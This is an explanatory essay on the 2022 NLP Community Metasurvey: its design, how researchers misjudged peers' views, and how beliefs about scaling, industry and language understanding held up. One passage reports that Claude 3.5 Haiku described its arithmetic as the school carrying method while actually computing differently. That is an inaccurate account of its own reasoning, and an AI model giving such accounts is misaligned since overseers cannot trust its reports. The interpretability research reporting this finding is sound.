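# The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey and how its respondents' beliefs about AI held up

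## How the survey was run and how well researchers predicted one another

The NLP Community Metasurvey was an opinion survey of active researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies and builds computer systems for handling human language. Julian Michael and ten colleagues, most of them at New York University, ran it in May and June 2022. They asked respondents whether they agreed with each of 32 disputed statements about the field, and to estimate what share of their peers would agree. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) first published the results as a preprint, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) published a revised version under the same title at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences are the main venues for NLP research.

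The field was in upheaval at the time. Language models, neural networks that learn to predict text, had grown into systems such as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and Google's PaLM (2022), which wrote fluent prose and handled many tasks without special training. Much of the improvement came from using more computing power, more data and larger networks, an approach called scaling that was led by large companies. Researchers disagreed about how much scaling could achieve, whether the models understood anything, and whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was a suitable subject for NLP. ChatGPT, which brought these arguments to the general public, came out about six months after the survey.

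### Statements, scale and sample

The survey's design came from philosophy, where PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, surveyed philosophers on thirty standard questions in November 2009. That survey drew 3,226 respondents, and 727 people took a companion "metasurvey" in which they predicted the results. The organisers suspected that a field's received wisdom often rests on what most people think most people think. Michael and colleagues call a mistaken belief about what others in the field think a false sociological belief, and they argue that such beliefs do harm. A young researcher may drop a topic because they wrongly think reviewers will not value it. Authors may write pages defending a position that hardly anyone disputes, or rest an argument on a premise that half their readers reject.

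The eleven authors chose the statements by drawing up a long list of issues that researchers argued about in public, voting, and keeping roughly the top thirty. In February and March 2022 they tested these on about 26 people in six pilot sessions and discussed leading or confusing questions with them afterwards. According to *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a forum post by a member of the team, pilot participants pushed for wording that people would see as open to dispute, which is largely why one statement has "will", another "is likely" and another "plausible". A commenter objected that "plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one reader and bare possibility to another. The objection seems right, and this ambiguity makes agreement rates hard to compare across statements. Michael (2022), in *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*, had already warned that the choice of questions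 was subjective and biased.

Respondents rated each statement on a four-point scale: agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree, or disagree. The authors left out a midpoint because they wanted people to decide which side they stood on, and they told anyone who leaned even slightly one way to choose the weak answer on that side. Respondents who still could not choose could say that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little to answer, or that they preferred not to say. Fewer than 20% gave one of these three answers on any statement.

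The agreement rate is the share of "agree" and "weakly agree" answers among respondents who took a side, so it includes many people who only leaned toward a statement. For example, 30% agreed that an "NLP winter", a fall of at least half in funding and jobs, would come within ten years, but only 7% chose "agree" rather than "weakly agree". The survey did not define "AGI" and "understand", its two most ambiguous terms, and asked respondents to use whichever definition they thought the community should use.

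The target population was everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years, 6,323 people by the team's count. The team advertised on Twitter, through the ACL's mailing list and with flyers and stickers at the 2022 conference in Dublin, wrote personally to prolific authors, and promised $10 to charity for each completed survey. In all, 480 people finished it, of whom 327 belonged to the target population, about 5% of it. All the published results are based on those 327. Bourget and Chalmers got a much higher response rate from philosophers. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, they report answers from 931 of the 1,974 people in their target group, or 47%.

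The sample of 327 was also unbalanced, with 73% working in academia and 22% in industry. Faculty and senior managers made up 41%. Respondents were more likely than ACL members to live in the United States (58% against 35%) and less likely to live in Asia and the Pacific (8% against 26%). About three quarters followed NLP on Twitter, and 37% had heard of the survey there.

The usual margin of error therefore understates the uncertainty in the survey's results. For example, 36% of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. If about 300 people had answered as a random sample, the standard error would be the square root of 0.36 × 0.64 / 300, or 2.8 percentage points. The 95% margin is about twice that, roughly 5 points either way, which would put the true figure between 31% and 41%. But that margin covers only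 random sampling error. It leaves out a further error, of unknown size, that arises if people who follow NLP on Twitter, know the authors, or will spend twenty minutes on a survey like this think differently from the 95% who didn't take it.

Pollsters often correct a skewed sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. Michael and colleagues decided against this, for good reasons. They had no census of the target population, only proxies such as ACL membership. Some groups were also too small to weight reliably. Asia and the Pacific made up 8% of the sample of 327, or about 26 people, and each of their answers would have to count more than three times to match the region's share of the membership. The few researchers there who responded were also probably unlike their colleagues who did not. But without weighting, the sample's makeup can skew the results. 61% of US residents agreed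 that a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans, so the overall figure of 51% depends heavily on how many people from each region responded.

The two versions of the paper differ on some percentages. In the text of the preprint, Michael and colleagues report that 74% agreed that private firms have too much influence on the field and 82% expected industry to produce the most-cited papers. In the charts of the 2023 version, the figures are 77% and 86%. The 2023 text also has mistakes. An appendix repeats the old industry figures. Elsewhere, agreement that the field focuses too much on scale is 71% in the text but 72% in the chart, and predicted agreement on the need for expert-designed assumptions is 31% in the text but 37% in the chart. None of these differences changes a conclusion, and the 2023 charts are the better source.

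### What respondents thought their peers believed

At the end of each group of statements came the meta-questions. For every statement, respondents predicted what percentage of the target population would agree or weakly agree, out of those who took a side. They chose one of five ranges: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. The authors then counted each choice at the midpoint of its range and took the average. If half the respondents tick 40–60% and the other half 60–80%, for example, the average prediction is 60%. These were the five largest misjudgments:

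| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Predicted | Error of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up established techniques could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% | 30 points too high |
| NLP should take in more insight from fields such as cognitive science | 82% | 53% | 29 points too low |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a score, for comparing models) | 88% | 65% | 23 points too low |
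| Industry will produce the most-cited papers of the next ten years | 86% | 64% | 22 points too low |
| The main ethical problems of current systems reduce to data quality and model accuracy | 25% | 47% | 22 points too high |

On scaling, respondents thought they belonged to an evenly divided field, when five in six of those who took a side rejected the claim. On interdisciplinary work, only 11% of predictions fell in the correct range. Something similar happened with a separate multiple-choice question about where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, with 33%, was problem formulation and task design, and only 12% of respondents expected it to come first. (A fifth of them had ranked "other" as the most popular answer, which almost nobody chose. The authors assumed that these people had numbered the list backwards, and reversed it.)

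On four other questions, the average prediction was within two percentage points of the actual result. 58% agreed that understanding AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and the average prediction was 56%. 57% agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards AGI, exactly as predicted. 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, against a prediction of 37%, and 51% agreed that a text-only model could understand language, against a prediction of 49%. Michael and colleagues conclude that the community knows it is divided over AGI and language understanding, so a writer who takes either side for granted will lose much of the audience.

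Over all 32 statements, the average prediction missed by about 12 points. Guessing 50% every time would have missed by about 17, so the pooled predictions of several hundred specialists about their own colleagues reduced the error by little more than a quarter. The good predictions on AGI and language understanding are also less impressive given that a guess of 50% comes close on both. The prediction on catastrophe is better evidence that respondents knew something about one another, because it was well away from 50%.

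### Why the predictions missed

One mundane explanation, which the authors also raise, is that predictions are pulled towards the middle. People who are unsure pick a range near 50%, and averaging over people who err in different directions brings the result closer still to 50%. The results support this, since average predictions ran only from 35% to 73% while the answers ran from 17% to 89%, and on 23 of the 32 statements the prediction was nearer to 50% than the answer was. Philosophers made the same mistake. *What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2014) found that about 90% of those who chose between the two options would divert a runaway trolley in the well-known thought experiment, while their colleagues had expected about 70%.

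The predictions spanned about half the range of the answers, so suppose the pull towards the middle had put each one halfway between the true answer and 50%. Respondents would then have predicted 69% for the complaint about benchmarks and 68% for industry's lead. They actually predicted 65% and 64%, so the pull explains most of the error on those two questions. It explains much less of the error on scaling, where they would have predicted about 34% but said 47%, and on interdisciplinary insight, where they would have predicted 66% but said 53%.

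A pull towards the middle also cannot carry a prediction past 50%. Yet respondents expected only 42% to agree that one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would take clear inspiration from linguistics or cognitive science, and 61% did. They expected 38% to say that NLP would need explicit linguistic structure, such as syntax trees, to solve some important problems, and 50% did. So on these questions, beyond the statistical effect, researchers really did think their peers were keener on scale, and less interested in the study of language and mind, than those peers were.

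Vocal people on social media could have created that impression, and Michael and colleagues lean towards this explanation. It fits their result on the ACL's restrictions on circulating papers during anonymous review, which were debated intensely on Twitter. Respondents expected only 51% of their peers to support such restrictions, but 63% did. The explanation fits the AGI result less well, because people argued noisily about AGI too, and respondents still judged correctly how divided their peers were. Comparing the errors of Twitter users with those of the fifth of respondents who don't use Twitter would test the explanation directly.

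The paper also suggests that the respondents, who were mostly academics, may have imagined a more industrial field when they predicted their peers' views. The differences between sectors give this explanation little support. In academia, 82% thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58% in industry. Respondents predicted 61% overall, which fits those figures only if they believed that about seven in eight of their peers worked in industry. The explanation cannot account for the prediction about interdisciplinary insight, because even among industry researchers 68% agreed, well above the 53% that respondents predicted for the whole field.

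Agreement was higher than predicted on 24 of the 32 statements and lower on only seven, and the wording may be part of the reason. All the statements were assertions, many of them forceful, and the organizers chose not to show some respondents a negated version, which would have revealed any tendency to agree with whatever was stated. They argue that problems of interpretation affect answers and predictions alike, so comparing the two is still meaningful. That is not obvious for this problem, since a person can drift into agreeing with a strong sentence without expecting others to do the same. Still, only 17% agreed with the statement on scaling, which suggests that respondents could reject a strong sentence when they wanted to.

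More confident respondents did not predict more accurately. In the preprint, Michael and colleagues report that the 5% of respondents who called themselves "completely confident" in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 points, and the "slightly confident" had the smallest, 18.5. (These errors are larger than the 12 points above because individual mistakes partly cancel in an average.) This gap was the only statistically significant difference between confidence groups, but the most confident group had only about fifteen people, so it would be rash to conclude that confidence makes people worse at predicting.

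### Two loose camps

Michael and colleagues also used rank correlations to examine which opinions go together. These run from −1 (the more people agree with one statement, the less they agree with the other) through 0 (no relation) to +1. Respondents who thought a text-only model could understand language also tended to see recent progress as a step towards AGI (+0.42) and to think that scaling could suffice (+0.30). They tended to reject the claims that the field focused too much on scale (−0.35) and that linguistic structure was necessary (−0.38). The paper calls the people at the two ends of this range of views "LM optimists" and "LM pessimists" (LM is short for language model). The strongest correlation between statements from different parts of the survey (+0.43) was between the views that the field focused too much on scale and that private firms had too much influence, so the pessimists'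 complaint about scale was partly a complaint about industry.

These correlations are weak to moderate. Even at +0.43, one opinion accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the other. A principal component analysis leads to the same conclusion. This method finds the combination of answers along which respondents differ most, then the next such combination, and so on. The analysis used 101 features for each person, covering both opinions and background. The first component separates optimists from pessimists and explains 11.7% of the variance. The second, interpreted in the paper as concern about fast progress, explains 5.5%. It took 34 components to explain 80%.

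They labelled the first component "Scaling Maximalism", which is slightly misleading because the claim that scaling would suffice is not among the five items with the largest weights, perhaps because so few people agreed with it. Respondents' backgrounds explained even less about their answers than their other opinions did. The strongest demographic correlation was −0.25, between working in industry and agreeing that firms had too much influence.

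### Which statements time can test

Few of the 32 statements are forecasts that somebody could simply look up later. They sort roughly as follows, with agreement rates in brackets:

| Kind of statement | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast with a date | 4 | Linguistics or cognitive science will inspire one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 (61%); industry will produce the most-cited papers up to 2032 (86%); an NLP winter will come by 2032 (30%) or by 2052 (62%) |
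| Forecast about this century, or without a date | 5 | Scaling will suffice (17%); linguistic structure (50%) or expert-designed assumptions (51%) will be necessary; change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution (73%) or a catastrophe (36%) is plausible |
| Claim about what is possible in principle | 4 | A text-only model could understand language (51%); tests that use only text can measure understanding (36%) |
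| Judgment of value, priority or quality | 19 | The field focuses too much on scale (72%); most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value (67%); governments should regulate NLP (41%) |

Events could prove the two statements with "plausible" right, but not wrong. A catastrophe in 2070 would vindicate the 36% who agreed, but a century without one would not prove the other 64% right, since plausible things often fail to happen. The claims about what is possible in principle depend on the meaning of words such as "understand", so a better model can't settle them until people agree on those meanings. No event can refute the judgments outright, though hindsight can make some look wiser or more foolish. For example, whether researchers in 2022 paid too much attention to scale depends partly on what scale later achieved.

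In 2017 Dražen Prelec and colleagues proposed that when only an informed minority knows the answer to a factual question, one should pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if it is not the most popular. Michael and colleagues note that trials of this rule on forecasts have given positive but mixed results, and they decline to treat it as a guide to the truth in their own survey. If applied there, the rule would favour the view that scaling is not enough, since 83% of respondents rejected its sufficiency when they had expected 53% to. It would also favour the view that the leading systems of 2030 will draw on linguistics or cognitive science. The 2030 prediction can be checked in about three years, but the question of scaling could stay open until the end of the century.

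## Whether scaling would be enough, and who would lead the research

Respondents misjudged their peers' views most badly on scaling. The organizers asked separately whether more scale would ever be enough, whether something else was essential, and whether the field focused too much on scale. Someone could hold the last view without the other two.

| Topic | Central wording | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
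| Scaling suffices | Given the computing power and data this century could supply, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques will be sufficient to practically solve" every important NLP problem | 17% |
| Linguistic structure | "Discrete general-purpose representations of language structure grounded in linguistic theory", such as syntax trees, are a must for some important problems | 50% |
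| Inductive bias | "Expert-designed strong inductive biases", such as universal grammar or symbolic systems, are a must for some important problems | 51% |
| Outside inspiration | Of the five most-cited systems of 2030, one or more "will take clear inspiration from specific, non-trivial results" in recent linguistics or cognitive science | 61% |
| Research priorities | "Currently, the field focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models" | 72% |

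An inductive bias is an assumption that designers build into a system to steer what it learns from data. One example is universal grammar, the theory that all humans share an innate core of grammar. Women (65%) agreed far more often than men (42%) with the survey's statement on linguistic structure. Respondents most often chose problem formulation and task design (33%) as the source of future advances, ahead of scaling, better algorithms and better data.

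Of those who took a side, 83% denied that scaling would suffice, but only 50% thought linguistic structure was necessary. Even if the 83% included everyone who thought linguistic structure was necessary, that leaves 33%, so at least about a third of respondents rejected both views. This figure is approximate because slightly different people took a side on each statement. These respondents apparently thought NLP needed something new other than more scale or explicit linguistics, but no statement in the survey described that position.

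### The case for scale and the case for structure

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Sutton described the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the problem into their programs, which helped at first. Then progress levelled off, and a simpler approach that could use far more computing power overtook theirs. Michael and colleagues quote his conclusion that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He had two such methods in mind, search and learning.

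NLP had its own examples. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 researchers, some of whom remembered statistical models displacing rule-based systems. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all later language models. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine oral history of the field, Ellie Pavlick of Brown University described a workshop talk by one of the transformer's inventors, who cheerfully presented it as a pile of arbitrary decisions that owed nothing to the study of language and worked very well. Sam Bowman, a co-author of the metasurvey, used to check entries to a benchmark leaderboard and noticed that the gains came increasingly from scaling up old or simple ideas.

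One argument for building structure into models is that children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the number of words GPT-3 trained on, which suggests that people bring something to the task that the models lack. Built-in knowledge should also help most in languages with little written text, where money cannot buy much more data.

Its defenders also point to its exactness. Someone who knows the rule for multiplication can apply it to numbers of any length, but a system that has only picked up patterns may fail on longer ones. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the GPT models of late 2023 seemed good at multiplication until the numbers had three or four digits. In a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) made the general argument that language models reason plausibly but without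 guarantees, while formal reasoning programs, which engineers use to verify chips and software, guarantee that their conclusions follow from the premises. Neurosymbolic AI tries to combine the two, and Jones's *This AI combo could unlock human-level intelligence* describes it as one of the most fashionable ideas in the field.

### What later systems added

After ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, many of the problems NLP researchers were working on disappeared in a day, Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Quanta Magazine. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania had been shocked earlier to find that GPT-3 could reproduce in about a month what had taken a doctoral student five years. Liam Dugan, then a student, had read the survey at the ACL conference and thought the people who believed in scaling were crazy.

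None of these systems contained syntax trees or graphs of meaning, which is strong evidence that the tasks NLP researchers worked on in 2022 didn't require linguistic structure. It doesn't refute the statement, which was only that *some* important problem would require it. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen denies that language is "done". But people can defend a claim of this form as long as one important problem is unsolved, so they can always move on to the next one. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who do this with AI in general, dismissing each achievement once it arrives and naming a new one that would change their minds.

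By 2023 Michael and colleagues were already wondering how far opinions had moved. They noted that more training data had brought further gains, but also that the best models used new techniques, which turned out to matter a great deal. Their example was Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

Scaled-up language models were still poor at hard mathematics. When the research group Epoch AI gave several of them problems unlike those in their training data, the best solved fewer than 2%, according to Scientific American. This changed with a new stage of training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning, and a program compares the final answers with the correct one. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones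 less likely, so nobody has to write out worked solutions or tell the network how to reason. In a simple version of the method, an attempt scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and its weight in training is its score minus the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. A success therefore counts for more when successes are rare.

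OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. On FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard problems, OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, raised the top score from 2% to 24%. The top score had reached 40.7% by the time Epoch AI published *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Benjamin Todd (2026) reported in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that it was 94% by September 2026. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted only 32% by the end of that year.

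In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 AI-written papers in mathematics and theoretical computer science (Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard optimization problems. Mathematicians were also using AI more in their own papers. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of new mathematics preprints that acknowledged using it rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Although mathematics is not NLP, language models were doing work that many people had expected only symbolic systems to do.

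Todd counts ordinary pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, among the methods that have kept working so far.

More computing power alone should bring smaller and smaller gains from this kind of training. The usual scaling law is L = E + A/C^α, where L is the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text), C is the computing power used in training, E is a floor no model can get below, and A and α are constants. If C grows by the same factor every year, A/C^α shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the loss falls by less each time. If the loss began to fall faster, that would suggest better methods, a sudden jump in computing power, or both.

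### Whether the 17% were right

Whether this record proves the 17% right depends on what counted as an "established existing technique" in mid-2022. Pretraining a transformer on text plainly counted. Two newer methods also existed, but were less clearly established. In instruction tuning with human feedback, people rank a model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before it answers. ChatGPT needed little beyond pretraining and human feedback, so its success supports the 17%.

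Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning did not exist in 2022. There was a precursor that March, when researchers at Stanford and Google trained a model on its own chains of reasoning that had led to right answers, but it was still a research prototype. Later gains in capability owe a lot to this kind of training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributes it to reasoning models. Todd names four drivers of recent progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computing power while a model answers, and software that lets models work as agents. Only pretraining was clearly standard practice in 2022.

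Sutton's Bitter Lesson has held up better than the view of the 17% who agreed with the survey's statement on scaling. Reinforcement learning over long chains of reasoning is a general method that combines learning with something close to search, and it improves with more computing power. Michael and colleagues call their statement a strong version of the Bitter Lesson. It is stronger because it adds the claim that the field already had the techniques it needed. That claim may never be fairly tested, because laboratories have moved on and nobody is likely to spend billions finding out how far the 2022 techniques would have gone by themselves.

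Respondents who rejected both scaling maximalism and linguistic structure came closest to what happened. Something new besides scale did matter, and it came from machine learning. They deserve only modest credit, though, because the survey did not ask what they expected instead.

Supporters of structure can reply that today's systems write and run computer code. OpenAI also released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a version for Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. Experts design programming languages and proof checkers, and both are symbolic systems, an example given in the survey's statement on inductive bias.

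The reply has some merit for that statement. If solving a problem includes knowing that the answer is right, a checker may be indispensable, and a checker used to assign rewards during training also affects what the model learns. But the checker is outside the model, while an inductive bias is normally part of the learner, and nobody built the rules of logic into these networks. The reply also doesn't support the 50% who wanted linguistic structure, because Lean contains no theory of syntax or word meaning in human languages.

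The forecast about the most-cited systems is for 2030 and looks doubtful. Michael and colleagues were surprised that 61% agreed with it, because even the leading systems of 2022 drew little from cognitive science beyond loose notions of neurons, attention and tokens, all much older than the fifty years the statement allowed. One could argue that reinforcement learning supports the forecast, since its early theory drew on the psychology of animal learning, but much of that psychology is also too old to count.

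The 33% who bet on problem formulation have a better case than it first seems. Tal Linzen of New York University told Quanta Magazine that he would never have expected people to get a language model to do almost anything just by typing an instruction. Researchers changed how they posed problems when they turned every task into an instruction and a reply, and when they looked for tasks that a program can mark. Both changes were also advances in training, so the survey's categories overlap. People also still choose many of the problems. Adam Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, points out that humans gave the AI both the mathematical questions and the history of earlier work on them.

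The 72% of respondents who thought the field too focused on scale were wrong if they meant that scaling would bring little further progress. But some may have worried that everyone was doing the same thing, a concern compatible with everything that scale has achieved. Gururaja and colleagues heard this concern from several researchers, one of whom complained that the field collapses onto one approach and abandons the rest. Their interviewees also disagreed about whether scaling up merely exploited a known method or explored something new. Some called it a reliable recipe that anyone with the hardware could follow, while a minority saw difficult engineering with surprising results.

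Many researchers stayed sceptical after ChatGPT. The report by AAAI included a survey of 475 people, 67% of them in academia. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. That is slightly below the 83% of 2022, but the difference can't show a trend, because the later respondents came from all of AI, the question was about AGI rather than practical NLP problems, and "current approaches" already included reasoning models by 2025.

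In the same survey, 61.8% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Only slightly more than half of the respondents answered the questions on reasoning, so this figure probably overrepresents people who work on reasoning. The estimate has also held up badly, because a neural network that sends its finished proof to a checker is not half symbolic in any obvious sense.

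### Who builds the models and who writes the papers

The new training methods came largely from companies, as most respondents would have expected, though many would have regretted it. 86% of respondents thought the most-cited papers of the next ten years were more likely to come from industry than from academia, and 77% (82% in academia, 58% in industry) thought private firms had too much influence. Some respondents commented that citations are a poor measure of value, which would explain how a person can hold both views.

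The complaint about influence is partly about secrecy. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's code, and researchers had to pay for access. Rogers told Quanta Magazine that testing such a system amounted to free product testing for its owner. Linzen found it confusing to have a scientific conversation with people who hold a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion. But somebody has to pay for the experiments. Beltagy compared large models to the Large Hadron Collider, a machine without which experimental physics could not advance. His own institute, a non-profit, released a fully open model called OLMo in 2024, so companies are not the only ones who can build these models, but few universities could afford to do the same.

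Companies lead in building models. AAAI's panel accepts that cost and scale have kept academia from developing the leading ones. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, up from about 60% in 2023. But the same edition named academia as the top source of highly cited AI research. That count covers all of AI, so it doesn't settle whether the forecast about NLP was right, but it does show that leading in model building is weak evidence of leading in citations.

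In NLP itself, industry's presence among authors grew by 180% between 2017 and 2022, according to *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) by Mohamed Abdalla and colleagues. Companies produced the papers that introduced the transformer, Google's BERT and GPT-3, but these appeared before the survey, so they don't count towards its forecast. Some firms have since become less open. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, data and training method from its 2023 report on the model. If a company keeps its best ideas secret, the citations go to those who publish, though these may also be companies. DeepSeek in China, for example, described its method for training a reasoning model in January 2025. The 86% may well be right, but their forecast runs until 2032.

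### The forecast of an NLP winter

Thirty percent of respondents expected an "NLP winter" by 2032, in which funding would halve. That forecast looks wrong so far, as generative AI companies raised $56 billion in venture capital in 2024, according to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. Christopher Potts of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that all the money in the world was now behind the field.

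Michael and colleagues suggested that people might expect a winter because progress might stall, a few rich laboratories might monopolise it, or NLP might be absorbed into the rest of AI. Progress has not stalled, but there are signs of the other two. Nazneen Rajani recalled that shortly after ChatGPT's release her employer, the AI company Hugging Face, dismissed part of its research team and moved the rest to training language models. Julian Michael, who led the metasurvey, said that NLP would become irrelevant if it did not adapt, that to some extent this had already happened, and that he was now an AI alignment researcher. Someone who counts only jobs in the older kind of NLP could therefore see a decline even while others see a boom.

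The forecast could still come true in a way that few respondents would have pictured. A winter is defined as a fall from the peak, so a higher peak makes one easier to reach. If funding grew to ten times its 2022 level and then halved, the drop would meet the funding part of the definition, even though the field would still have five times as much money as in 2022.

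## Whether language models understand language, and whether benchmarks can show it

The optimists and pessimists about scale also tended to disagree over whether language models could understand anything. Of the respondents who took a side, 51% agreed that, with enough data and computing power, some model trained only on text could "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Agreement rose to 67% for models that also receive images, or data from sensors and motors. Only 36% thought that text-only benchmarks could measure understanding, even in principle.

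In the United States, 61% of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Men were also more likely than women to think so (58% against 37%), and to think that benchmarks could measure understanding (43% against 21%). Michael and colleagues left "understand" undefined because any definition risked begging the question, and some respondents would certainly have objected to it. Many respondents complained that this made the statements harder to answer, though only 3–5% called any of them ill-posed. Without a shared definition, it is impossible to tell how much these groups disagreed about the models and how much about the meaning of the word.

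Subtracting 36% from 51% suggests that at least 15% of respondents thought a text-only model could understand language but text-only tests could not show it. These beliefs are compatible, because a system can pass a test by memorizing answers or exploiting quirks in the questions. Someone who holds both may want other evidence, such as a look at what happens inside the model.

### Whether form can give meaning

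Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against the view that language models understand language in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They defined form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the link between an expression and what its speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Understanding an expression means identifying that intent. Language models are trained only on expressions, so Bender and Koller concluded that they have nothing from which to learn the link to intents.

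They illustrated this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and eventually it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", because B has said similar things before and A reads a meaning into the reply. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus can't give her useful advice because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

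Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and got useless advice. Today's chatbots answer it sensibly. This weakens the example more as a prediction about behaviour than as an argument about meaning, since a defender can reply that chatbots, unlike the octopus, were trained on text from millions of people, many of whom discussed bears.

Some opponents reject the definition. In one philosophical tradition, the meaning of a word lies in how people use it and what they infer from it. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill applied this idea to language models in *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), arguing that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. For example, people understand "mortgage" by knowing that it is a loan secured by a house and that a borrower who stops paying may lose the house, rather than by having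 someone point at one. A model can learn these facts from text.

Other opponents accept that meaning involves the world but think text contains enough traces of it. People write about real places and objects, so the patterns in their writing partly follow the patterns in the world. William Merrill and colleagues (2021) studied a formal version of this idea, in which a learner can find out from text whether two expressions have equal values, much as code might assert that x equals y. They proved that such a learner can work out which expressions mean the same thing if each has the same value wherever it appears. If values depend on context, the task can become impossible for any computer. Human languages are full of context-dependent words such as "I" and "here", so the result gives some support to the pessimists. But it concerns recovering meaning exactly, which is far more than understanding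 in "some non-trivial sense".

### What researchers found inside the models

Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained a second, simpler network, called a probe, to read the state of the board from the first network's internal activity, and the probe was right about nearly every square. When they changed that activity to represent a different position, the first network's predicted moves changed to match. So training on sequences of moves alone had produced something like a model of the board, which the network used to make its predictions.

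There is similar evidence for language. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) recovered the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from the activity of a model trained on text. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal step representing Texas, and when they replaced it with California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. But the same team found that the model's explanation of its arithmetic didn't match its computation. It added two numbers by estimating the total along one path and computing the last digit along another, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one.

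Behavioural studies have found many such mismatches. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) asked models to define concepts, such as a rhyme scheme, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognize examples or write their own. Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could usually name a celebrity's mother, but could much less often name the celebrity when given the mother's name. These studies tested older models, and newer ones may well be more consistent.

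Neither kind of evidence settles the question, because people who accept all of it can still disagree about what "understand" means. If understanding means having an internal representation and using it to get answers right, the Othello and Dallas experiments are good evidence of it, and the failures show that it is patchy. Bender and Koller would still count a map built from text as form rather than meaning. Their conclusion follows from what a text-only model had access to, so nothing found inside the model could change it. I think the 51% who agreed have the better case on the survey's wording, because "some non-trivial sense" is a low bar that a model could meet without understanding language as people do.

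The text-only question also matters less in practice than it did in 2022. Leading models now take images as input and act through software tools. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Bender and Koller granted that a system would have more than form to learn from if it learned a programming language from code with tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs. Developers now routinely train models by running the code the models write and rewarding what works. The statement that 67% of respondents accepted is therefore closer to the systems people use than the text-only statement is, though a third rejected even that one.

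### The 2025 survey on intelligence

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a follow-up. It collected 303 complete responses from researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Of these respondents, 29% agreed that current systems based on large language models were intelligent, and about 40% expected future systems built on similar technology to be. When choosing which entities were intelligent, they selected LLM-based systems less often than ants but more often than amoebas. Building intelligent systems was a research goal for 16.2% of respondents, while 72.5% wanted to add to scientific knowledge. Respondents who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely than the others to think such systems already existed.

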